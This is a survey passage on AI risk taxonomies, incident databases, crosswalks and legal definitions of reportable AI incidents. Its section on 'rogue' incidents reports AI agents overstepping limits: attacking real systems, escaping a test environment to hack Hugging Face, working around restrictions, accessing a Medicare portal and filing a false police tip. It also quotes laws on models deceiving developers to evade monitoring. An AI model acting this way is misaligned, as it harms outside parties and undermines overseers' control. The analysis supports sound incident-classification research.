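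*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two linked resources of this kind. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) provides a structure for describing a use of AI and its risks, because the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies hierarchies of terms for that structure, drawn from the AI Act and international standards. A developer might use the two to record that a system ranks job applicants, that its risks include unfair rejection, and that applicants bear the harm. A regulator could then search many such records for systems that affect applicants, even if companies had described their products differently.

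The ontologies were designed around questions that users would need to answer, such as whether a system counts as high-risk and what its documentation must contain. Covering these questions is a reasonable test of usefulness, but an ontology can cover them all and still contain categories that two people would apply differently.

Keeping up with the law was harder, because the work spanned seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024, and amendments to the Act came into force in July 2026. The ontologies cover AI systems but not general-purpose models, for which the Act has a different process. To make the ontologies easier to maintain and reuse, Golpayegani and colleagues had them added to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops by consensus.

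Few other taxonomies are available in this form. Golpayegani and colleagues name Eticas's taxonomy and IBM's AI Risk Atlas, which sorts risks by where they originate, such as training data or output. The MIT repository is available only as a spreadsheet. They also point out that the Artificial Intelligence Ontology has 444 concepts but no properties relating them to one another, which makes it closer to a glossary.

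### Matching one list to another

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Eticas publishes matches between its categories and those of 18 other frameworks, and labels them "exact", "close" or "narrow". Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that a single test of personal-information leakage can therefore supply evidence for seven frameworks, though this works only if the matches are right.

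They list their category as an exact match for the MIT subdomain on compromised privacy. The descriptions suggest otherwise:

| Case | MIT subdomain | Eticas category |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a home address from its training data | Yes | Yes |
| A model reveals personal data that another user entered | Yes | Yes |
| A model correctly infers from someone's posts that they are ill | Yes | No |
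| A model leaks a company's confidential designs | Yes | No |

The MIT subdomain explicitly includes inferring private facts and losing confidential intellectual property, but Eticas lists neither among its mechanisms for leaking personal information. The Eticas category therefore matches only part of the MIT subdomain, so the correct label would be a "broad" match, meaning that the MIT subdomain is wider.

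Suppose a database has 100 incidents under the MIT subdomain, of which 70 are leaks of personal data, 20 are inferences and 10 are leaked designs. A program that used the exact match would report 100 leaks of personal data, 43% too many. Converting in the other direction is safe, because all 70 leaks belong under the MIT subdomain. The same is true of test results. A model that fails the Eticas test has a privacy problem in MIT's sense, but a model that passes might still be very good at guessing who is ill.

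Errors of this kind can spread. Eticas publishes its taxonomy in SKOS, a W3C standard for vocabularies. In SKOS, if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. Eticas also lists its category as an exact match for "revealing personal information in output" in IBM's atlas. Software could therefore treat the MIT and IBM categories as identical, although a leaked design isn't personal information.

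Some categories overlap without either containing the other. Eticas labels the AI Act's provision on "confidentiality attacks" a narrow match, which implies that such attacks are a subset of personal-information leaks. But an attacker might steal trade secrets, and personal data can leak without an attack. Matching smaller pieces would help. Eticas already separates mechanisms, so it could match each one and leave the rest of the provision unmatched.

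Matches also go out of date. Eticas has since broadened this category and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". The new category may cover the leaked designs but doesn't obviously cover the inferences, so someone would have to check the match again.

Comparing definitions is only a first step in matching two taxonomies, because people may not apply the categories as defined. A better crosswalk would come from having two groups of raters label the same few hundred cases, each using a different taxonomy, and counting how often each pair of labels coincides. If nearly every case in one category fell into a single category of the other taxonomy, and the reverse was also true, the two categories could be treated as an exact match. If the cases were spread across several categories, the counts would show where to split the categories.

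## Sorting incidents from AI systems in use

Incident databases hold the kind of cases that such a comparison needs. Each record describes something an AI system did, or helped someone do, so sorting the records tests whether categories that look clear in a list of risks fit actual events. However, most records come from news stories, and reporters can usually find out what a system was for but seldom learn why it failed.

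### The main databases

Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID). Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it had grown to more than 750 incidents, backed by over 3,000 reports. The editors must decide what counts as one incident. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who claimed childcare benefits, and many children went into foster care. This could count as one incident or as one for each family, and it is unclear when it began or ended. The AIID has a single entry for it, but separate entries for accidents involving the same model of car. The number of incidents in the database therefore depends partly on the editors' choices.

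Annotators have applied two main taxonomies to the AIID, each to roughly a quarter of the incidents it held in 2024. The CSET taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, classifies harm as either tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, which often depends on social norms. It also separates harm that happened from near misses and from harm that might happen later.

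The GMF taxonomy (goals, methods and failures) covers what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the harm. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor ask annotators to mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first batch of incidents, about half the labels were "known" and half "potential".

A separate repository, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has more than 2,200 incidents, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sets out a taxonomy for the repository, with nine types of harm, such as physical, financial and reputational, divided into 69 specific harms. An incident can be assigned several harms, each marked "actual" or "potential".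 The working group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents and revised definitions that caused disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had yet tested the taxonomy.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news stories automatically, which makes it larger but less tidy. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three sources and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, including 6,129 from the OECD monitor. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the monitor out because no person reviews its entries and it defines "incident" more broadly.

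### Incidents and hazards

In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
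- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. An expert group and government officials took more than 18 months to agree on the definitions, starting from a review of how other industries define such terms. They deliberately left each jurisdiction free to decide how much to cover, which presumably made agreement easier, so two governments could adopt the same definition of an incident and still count different events.

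"Hazard" is another case of jingle. In safety engineering it means a possible source of harm, but the OECD defines it as an event. The AIID's definition of an incident includes "near harm", so it lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as Incident 8. Under the OECD's definition, they would be a hazard if nobody came to harm. The AIID also uses the term "issue" for harm that hasn't yet happened or that nobody has detected. Its editors planned to bring issues into line with the OECD's hazards, but that alone wouldn't settle whether near misses are incidents or hazards.

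### Which labels coders agree on

Two recent studies report agreement between labellers for separate fields. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, label the same tenth of their incidents, and repeated this three times. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, and two researchers independently labelled a sample of 150. Most of the figures in that study are for Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 supports firm conclusions and 0.67 only tentative ones.

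| Field | Labelled by | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk (24 options) | Two language models | 0.88–0.90 |
| Organisation that provided the system | Two language models | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | Two language models | 0.76–0.83 |
| Whether the harm arose in the system, its use or society | Two language models | 0.73–0.80 |
| Organisation that deployed the system | Two language models | 0.66–0.84 |
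| Category of harm | Two people | 0.73 |
| Main failure behind the harm | Two people | 0.67 |
| Whether to assume a worst case | Two people | 0.58 |

The models' figures are higher, but both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes. Opus 5.5 also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across all fields combined. This is useful evidence for the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, which Allmendinger and colleagues used as their types of risk, though the comparison involved only one human coder.

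Some of the variation comes from differing definitions. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AIID listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues use the EU AI Act's narrower definition of a deployer, so their coders ignored the database's labels.

Intent is one of the fields that coders label less reliably. Jiao and colleagues say that agreement was lowest where coders had to distinguish improper use from malicious use, or a breach of social norms from a breach of rules. A news story may describe what someone did with an image generator without establishing whether they meant to hurt anyone.

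Coders also struggle when a report doesn't establish whether harm occurred. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the wrong decision, so the researchers assumed it was. Jiao and colleagues flag such assumptions, but their two coders agreed less about when to use the flag (0.58) than about anything else.

An incident's technical cause seems hard to identify mainly for outsiders. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of a working AI service into four root causes, such as faults in infrastructure or in a model's settings. When they labelled 31 of the cases again, kappa was 0.89. Having only four categories helps, but the engineers also had the service's own incident records, while an AIID annotator may have only a newspaper's description of the system.

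No one seems to have published figures on how well coders agree about sector or severity. They probably agree on sector, since a report on a hospital's software will normally mention the hospital. Agreement on severity is more doubtful. In MIT's incident data, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, each incident has separate severity ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm of ten kinds, or 30 ratings in all. Coders probably agree less on the inferred ratings than on the direct ones.

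Even dates are often missing from incident records. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings, but the records for 865 of them (46%) didn't show when the harm began, so the researchers had to use the date in the database instead.

### One mistranslation in four schemes

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, because Facebook's software had translated his words into Hebrew as "attack them". This is Incident 72 in the AIID, and Pittaras and McGregor use it to demonstrate GMF. The GMF labels below are theirs, and the others follow from each scheme's definitions:

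| Scheme | What it classifies | Label |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal, method and technical failure | Translation; neural network; biased and limited training data |
| CSET | Tangible or intangible harm | Tangible if lost liberty is an observable loss, intangible if it is a violation of rights |
| AIAAIC | Type of harm | Human rights and civil liberties, and perhaps autonomy |
| OECD | Incident or hazard | Incident, if the arrest violated the man's rights |

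The schemes are compatible because they classify different things. GMF classifies the case as a problem with training data and AIAAIC as a problem with civil liberties, so someone who searched only one of them would get a partial account.

The evidence for the GMF failure labels is also thin. It is a general remark in a news report that Arabic's many dialects are hard for translation software. This doesn't show that a lack of training data caused this error. GMF has a "potential" marker for such cases, and anyone who counts causes without checking it will treat educated guesses as findings.

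None of the four labels records that police acted on an automatic translation. A similar omission matters in a case from Jiao and colleagues' data, where a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues allow one main failure for each incident, and here they chose the detector's unreliability. They mention that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but they don't count this as a failure. Li and colleagues let coders record every failure that contributed, so under their rule the missing check could count as well. The share of incidents attributed to technical faults therefore depends partly on how many causes a coder may record.

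### What a count of incidents measures

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents mixes three quantities. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

If the count doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or reporters may be paying more attention.

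Comparing two kinds of harm is harder still, because reporters notice some kinds much more than others. Suppose faked videos defraud 1,000 people, and relying on AI erodes the skills of 10,000. If one fraud in ten reaches a database but only one case of lost skill in 10,000 does, the database will show 100 frauds and one case of lost skill, even though lost skill is ten times as common. AIAAIC's definition of an incident also includes the word "sudden", so it tends to leave out slow harms.

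Trends in reported incidents are safer to interpret, provided that the share of harms reported stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues tested this approach on conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and articles that didn't describe an individual case, only one and three were left.

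Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the real number of such conversations from OpenAI's published percentages, ChatGPT's number of users and its share of web traffic to chatbots. They estimated 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with poor responses in 2.4 million and 4 million. The rate of poor responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though recorded incidents rose sharply. The total number of poor responses still rose, so the lower rate didn't mean less harm. These estimates rest on the big assumption that ChatGPT's figures apply to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues calculated a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per use was flat or falling.

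### Imagined risks and recorded ones

Incident records can still show what a list of imagined risks has missed. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared an early version of the MIT repository with 869 incidents from the AIID and with risks that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany models on the website Hugging Face. They used the repository's seven domains for all three. Four of the domains showed these shares:

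| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly mention discrimination and toxic content (44%) and technical failures and limitations (37%), which account for 27% and 24% of incidents.

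Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use. For developers, the gap is large enough to be convincing, although the figures count copied text. Developers often reuse another model's card, so the 37,401 mentions of risk in the model cards include only about 3,600 distinct ones.

The gap for researchers, between 17% and 22%, is much less certain because GPT-4o labelled the incidents, whereas people labelled the repository. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the repository, it classed as malicious use 32 risks that people had put elsewhere, about 3% of the list. The same tendency could explain more than half of the gap, unless GPT-4o also missed cases of malicious use. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these labels are defensible because the domains overlap. That is fair, but the size of the gap then depends on where one draws the boundary between domains.

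They also account for reporting bias unevenly. They defend researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm, which is rare in the database, by pointing out that slow harms seldom make the news. By the same reasoning, fraud and faked videos may be common in the database partly because news outlets report them.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work, built from both imagined and recorded cases. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to generate 8,356 scenarios for 2,078 job tasks from a United States government database of occupations. They added 222 incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a study that deliberately tested agents for weaknesses. They then sorted all of these into Li and colleagues' taxonomy, creating new categories for those that didn't fit, and ended with 15 categories and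 44 subcategories.

All the evidence for "Geopolitical and security risks" came from the incidents, because none of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in that category. "Capability erosion", in which workers lose skills or stop checking an agent's work, made up 21% of the generated scenarios. Incident databases tend to miss gradual harms of this sort.

La Malfa and colleagues warn that their percentages describe the scenarios, not how often the risks occur. Forty-five workers rated scenarios from their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, which is good evidence that the scenarios could happen. The researchers also checked that the categories were distinct by comparing the wording of their definitions. This is a weak test, because the same case can still fit two categories with differently worded definitions.

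In a more informative trial, 26 other workers sorted scenarios using three taxonomies and nearly always found a category that fitted. But 52% of their choices from the MIT taxonomy went to one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". An employer can learn very little about what to fix from a category that covers half of all cases. Two workers could also each find a category easily but pick different ones.

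Companies also describe possible risks in their filings with the US securities regulator, and Allmendinger and colleagues compared these with 1,901 incidents. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. This share depends on how broad the types are. It falls to 42% if the MIT repository's seven domains replace its 24 subdomains, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosure. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

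### Rogue, misaligned or misconfigured

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish accounts of their own agents' misbehaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI flagged two of the latest four as "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them. The count depends on how carefully OpenAI looks and what it decides to publish, so it does not measure how often the agents misbehave, and it could rise because monitoring has improved.

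These cases have no agreed name. When OpenAI published six of them in September, CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quoted a phrase that implies no cause. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, called them "safety incidents", but their web page's title called them "misalignment incidents". Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, used "going rogue", which suggests that the agents escaped control on purpose.

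Accounts of Anthropic's cases differ in the same way. During security tests before release, several of its models attacked real systems, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described "unauthorized access" and reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* quotes Anthropic's explanation, a "misconfiguration", and adds that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic also called the models' actions "misaligned", though within a narrow scope.

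In October 2026 Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It covers actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month. After an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal, Australia's prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, Information Age reported in November. Both the police and the prime minister blamed the companies, but neither statement explains why the agents acted as they did.

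| Label | What it implies about the cause |
|---|---|
| Unexpected or concerning | Nothing, since it describes how people reacted |
| Unauthorised access | Nothing, since it only means that the owner hadn't given permission |
| Misconfiguration | Someone set up the test wrongly |
| Unintended | No person meant it to happen |
| Misaligned | The model tends to act in ways its developer doesn't want |
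| Rogue | The agent deliberately escaped control |
| Unacceptable | Nothing about the agent, but the company is at fault |

"Misconfigured" and "misaligned" can both apply to the same incident. Without the misconfiguration that connected the model to the internet, the attacks in Anthropic's tests couldn't have reached anyone, and a more cautious model would have stopped when it saw signs that the targets were real. As in AISI's replays, Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks.

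"Unintended" is hard to code because the label depends on which entity is treated as the cause. The MIT repository's causal taxonomy classifies a risk by which entity caused it and whether that entity acted intentionally. The websites case is unintentional if the entity is Anthropic, but if it is Claude, a workaround for a restriction looks intentional, at least in the sense that it served the task. Two careful coders could therefore give the same event opposite labels for intent.

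The two definitions may also classify the police tip differently. Under the OECD's definition it is probably a hazard, because it could plausibly have led to a wrongful investigation but was marked as spam and apparently didn't. The AIID could count it as a near harm and therefore an incident. The Medicare case is more likely to be an incident under both, since access to medical data may breach a law that protects people's rights even if nobody suffers afterwards.

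Researchers could test how much these labels depend on who writes the account. One group of coders could label OpenAI's 19 cases from the company's descriptions, and another could use any statements by the affected organisations. Each group would record separately what the agent did, what allowed it to happen, who suffered and how long detection took. If the groups agreed on what the agent did but not on the cause, statistics on causes drawn from company reports would need independent checks.

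## Where laws and company policies draw their lines

When an AI agent breaks into an outsider's computers, its developer may have to tell a government, depending on how the law defines a reportable incident. The main laws on advanced AI define it very differently.

### Which incidents a company must report

The European Union imposes two reporting duties. One, in Article 73 of the AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The other duty, which already applies, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models on the market. Developers can meet this duty by following a voluntary Code of Practice.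 The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets out what to report and when.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as worded in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | What counts | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws on fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
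| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a breach; 2 for infrastructure |
| SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergency |

The four kinds in the state laws are:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results;
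2. a "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm;
3. loss of control of a model causes a death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The fourth kind of incident does not require any harm, so the OECD would probably class it as a hazard.

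The European code has no such minimum. A single death counts, even if the model led to it only indirectly, so a developer would have to report a suicide that its chatbot had probably contributed to. California and New York would require a report only if the developer had also lost control of the model.

Suppose a model on sale in Europe, large enough for all these laws to cover it, is doing routine programming for its developer. It breaks into a hospital group's network and copies patient records. Nobody suffers an injury, and the clean-up costs $20 million. Article 73 wouldn't apply, because a programming assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system. The other three texts would classify the event, and two worse versions of it, as follows:

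| Event | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records copied | Report in 5 days, if the breach is "serious" | No report | No report |
| The model also hid its activity from the developer's monitors | The same | Report in 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report in 72 hours, on the same condition |
| A patient also died because of the attack | Report in 5 days | Report in 15 days, if this was a "loss of control" | Report in 72 hours, on the same condition |

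The $20 million is 2% of the damage threshold in the state laws. "Loss of control" is harder to apply because neither law defines it, and a developer could argue that it had merely configured the model badly.

The two states also count their deadlines from different moments. Suppose the developer sees from its logs on 1 March that the attack probably killed the patient, and an investigation confirms this on 20 March. New York counts from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the report is due by 4 March. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. If discovering it means confirming it, the report is due by 4 April.

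A case like the first version arose in July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked the state to strengthen it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report depends on whether the code covered those models, whether the breach was "serious" and when OpenAI became aware of it.

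The match between the two states is weak evidence for their definition, because they did not arrive at it independently. New York's governor opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislators bargained for a few stricter terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

### Which models and capabilities count as dangerous

Laws define which models they cover mainly by training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. California and New York laws cover "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

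A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which is a big advantage over testing the finished model. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and the proxy goes out of date. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold or adding criteria based on capability. The state laws add up the compute from original training and later modifications, but they don't mention the compute behind a larger model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one.

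The texts also differ on which dangers they cover. The EU code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The states' list omits manipulation and includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model through every step of a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage, the EU code would treat this as a systemic risk, but the states' cyberattack clause wouldn't cover it.

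The code comes closer to researchers' categories because it lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. It defines deception more broadly, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whereas Summerfield and colleagues also require the model to have an accurate picture of the facts. A chatbot that repeats the same error to every customer because it has the facts wrong would be deceptive under the code's definition but not under theirs. SB 53 relies on the term "deceptive techniques" without defining it.

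These laws leave developers to decide what level of capability is too high. California and New York require large developers to set and publish their own thresholds. Under the EU code, developers are expected to define tiers of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all contain such thresholds or tiers. The companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 editions compared below may no longer be in force.

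Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and tests it with biology graduates. The share who write a workable plan for producing a known pathogen rises from 10% without the model to 30% with it.

| Text | Where it draws the line | The test result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 operations, then the developer's own tiers | Systemic risk presumed; the tiers decide the rest |
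| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, then the developer's own thresholds | Not a frontier model, so no duties |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using such weapons | Probably over the line, if a plan is enough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Probably over the line |
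| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Unclear |

The Google DeepMind entry is unclear because expected harm depends on facts outside the test. If ten such people try each year, a rise from 10% to 30% adds two workable plans a year. If one plan in 100 leads to an attack, that means one extra attack every 50 years on average. If one in 1,000 does, it means one every 500 years. The other two companies' lines don't require this calculation, but the developer still has to decide whether a rise from 10% to 30% is "significant" or "meaningful".

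The companies differ even more on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic set its lower threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's was an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic's threshold describes what a model can do, OpenAI's describes its effect on the company's staff, and Google DeepMind's describes its effect on the field, so a model could cross them in any order.

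### Three sources of disagreement

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI companies mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk. A capability level has no direct link to how likely or severe the harm would be, so any particular safeguard is harder to justify.

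Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's last model or a competitor's current one. A moving baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

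The Oxford-led team behind *Open Problems* sorts such difficulties into three types:

- Lack of scientific or technical consensus.
- Conflict with established risk management. Standards assume a clear boundary between a product's maker and its user, for instance, but companies adapt each other's models and build them into new products.
- Poor implementation, where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. The team puts the gaming of legal classifications here, such as presenting a system as low-risk to avoid regulation.

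This division is useful because each type calls for different work. More experiments might show whether the biology test predicts real attacks, but they won't stop a company from mislabelling its product. The types can also overlap. For example, a threshold may be easy to game because scientists haven't agreed on a better one, and stricter enforcement would then solve only part of the problem.

### Why a law's categories differ from a researcher's

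A law needs to set a line that officials can enforce, give a duty to a person or company, and stay stable enough for that company to plan. SB 53 is unusually explicit about these needs. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider the scientific literature, how simple each definition is to apply, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered.

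A scientific category needs none of this. Suppose a law applied to every model with an ADeLe level of at least 4 for logical reasoning. The level might describe the model far better than compute does, but the developer would learn it only after training, and a new rubric could change it. Researchers can split "reasoning" into two categories when the data support it, but if a legislature did so, a company that obeyed the law last year might be breaking it this year. Some risks also have no obvious duty-holder. For example, the MIT repository has a category for competition between AI developers, but no single company could file the report on it.

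Stability is a drawback when the evidence changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a partial solution, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. This argument is good for the required frameworks and risk assessments but weaker for incident reports, because the definition excluded the Hugging Face hack, just the sort of event future legislators would want to know about. The annual review of definitions also leaves out "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk".

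Governments can also rename a category without changing what it covers. In September 2026 a US executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, so the order gives that term a second meaning (jingle) and gives "artificial intelligence" a second name (jangle). Anyone who counts mentions of superintelligence in federal documents will find a jump in late 2026 caused by the renaming rather than by a change in the technology.

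### Whether different people see the same risks

Common definitions would be less useful if the people affected by a system saw different dangers in it. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such disagreements for three imagined systems: a self-driving vehicle, a fraud detector and a system that decides whether a patient needs surgery.

The researchers had GPT-4o list nine groups of stakeholders for each system, such as surgeons, patients and relatives, but did not survey any real people. They wrote each group into a description of the system, rephrased the description in six ways, and had IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, a tool that uses language models, choose the relevant risks. A risk counted for a group only if the tool chose it for every wording that had produced any risks. If the results differed between any two groups, the researchers recorded a conflict.

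| System | Groups | Risks | Risks with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

(The tool found no risks for one of the nine fraud-detection groups, so the researchers dropped it.)

These rates could be high even if the groups didn't differ. Suppose all nine groups should have the same label for a risk, and the tool gets each label wrong 5% of the time at random. At least two groups will then differ on 37% of risks. With an error rate of 10%, the figure is 61%. Running the same group through the tool twice would show how much of the conflict is noise.

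The descriptions also differed in substance. The surgeon was "using" the system, while the patient was someone it "impacts", so the tool may have listed different risks because the situations were different. Such lists are useful for identifying who might be harmed and how, but they aren't evidence of what surgeons or patients believe. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may miss the complexity of real ones, and that they used only one taxonomy and a yes-or-no label. In a fairly small follow-up study, real patients and surgeons could label the same risks and explain their choices.

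### One shared ontology or several linked ones

A single ontology for laws, companies and researchers would have large practical benefits. The developer in the hospital example could write one report instead of three. Governments could pool their records, which matters for rare events because a regulator that sees two cases a year learns little from its own files. One well-designed test could serve as evidence under several laws, provided everyone accepted the same baseline.

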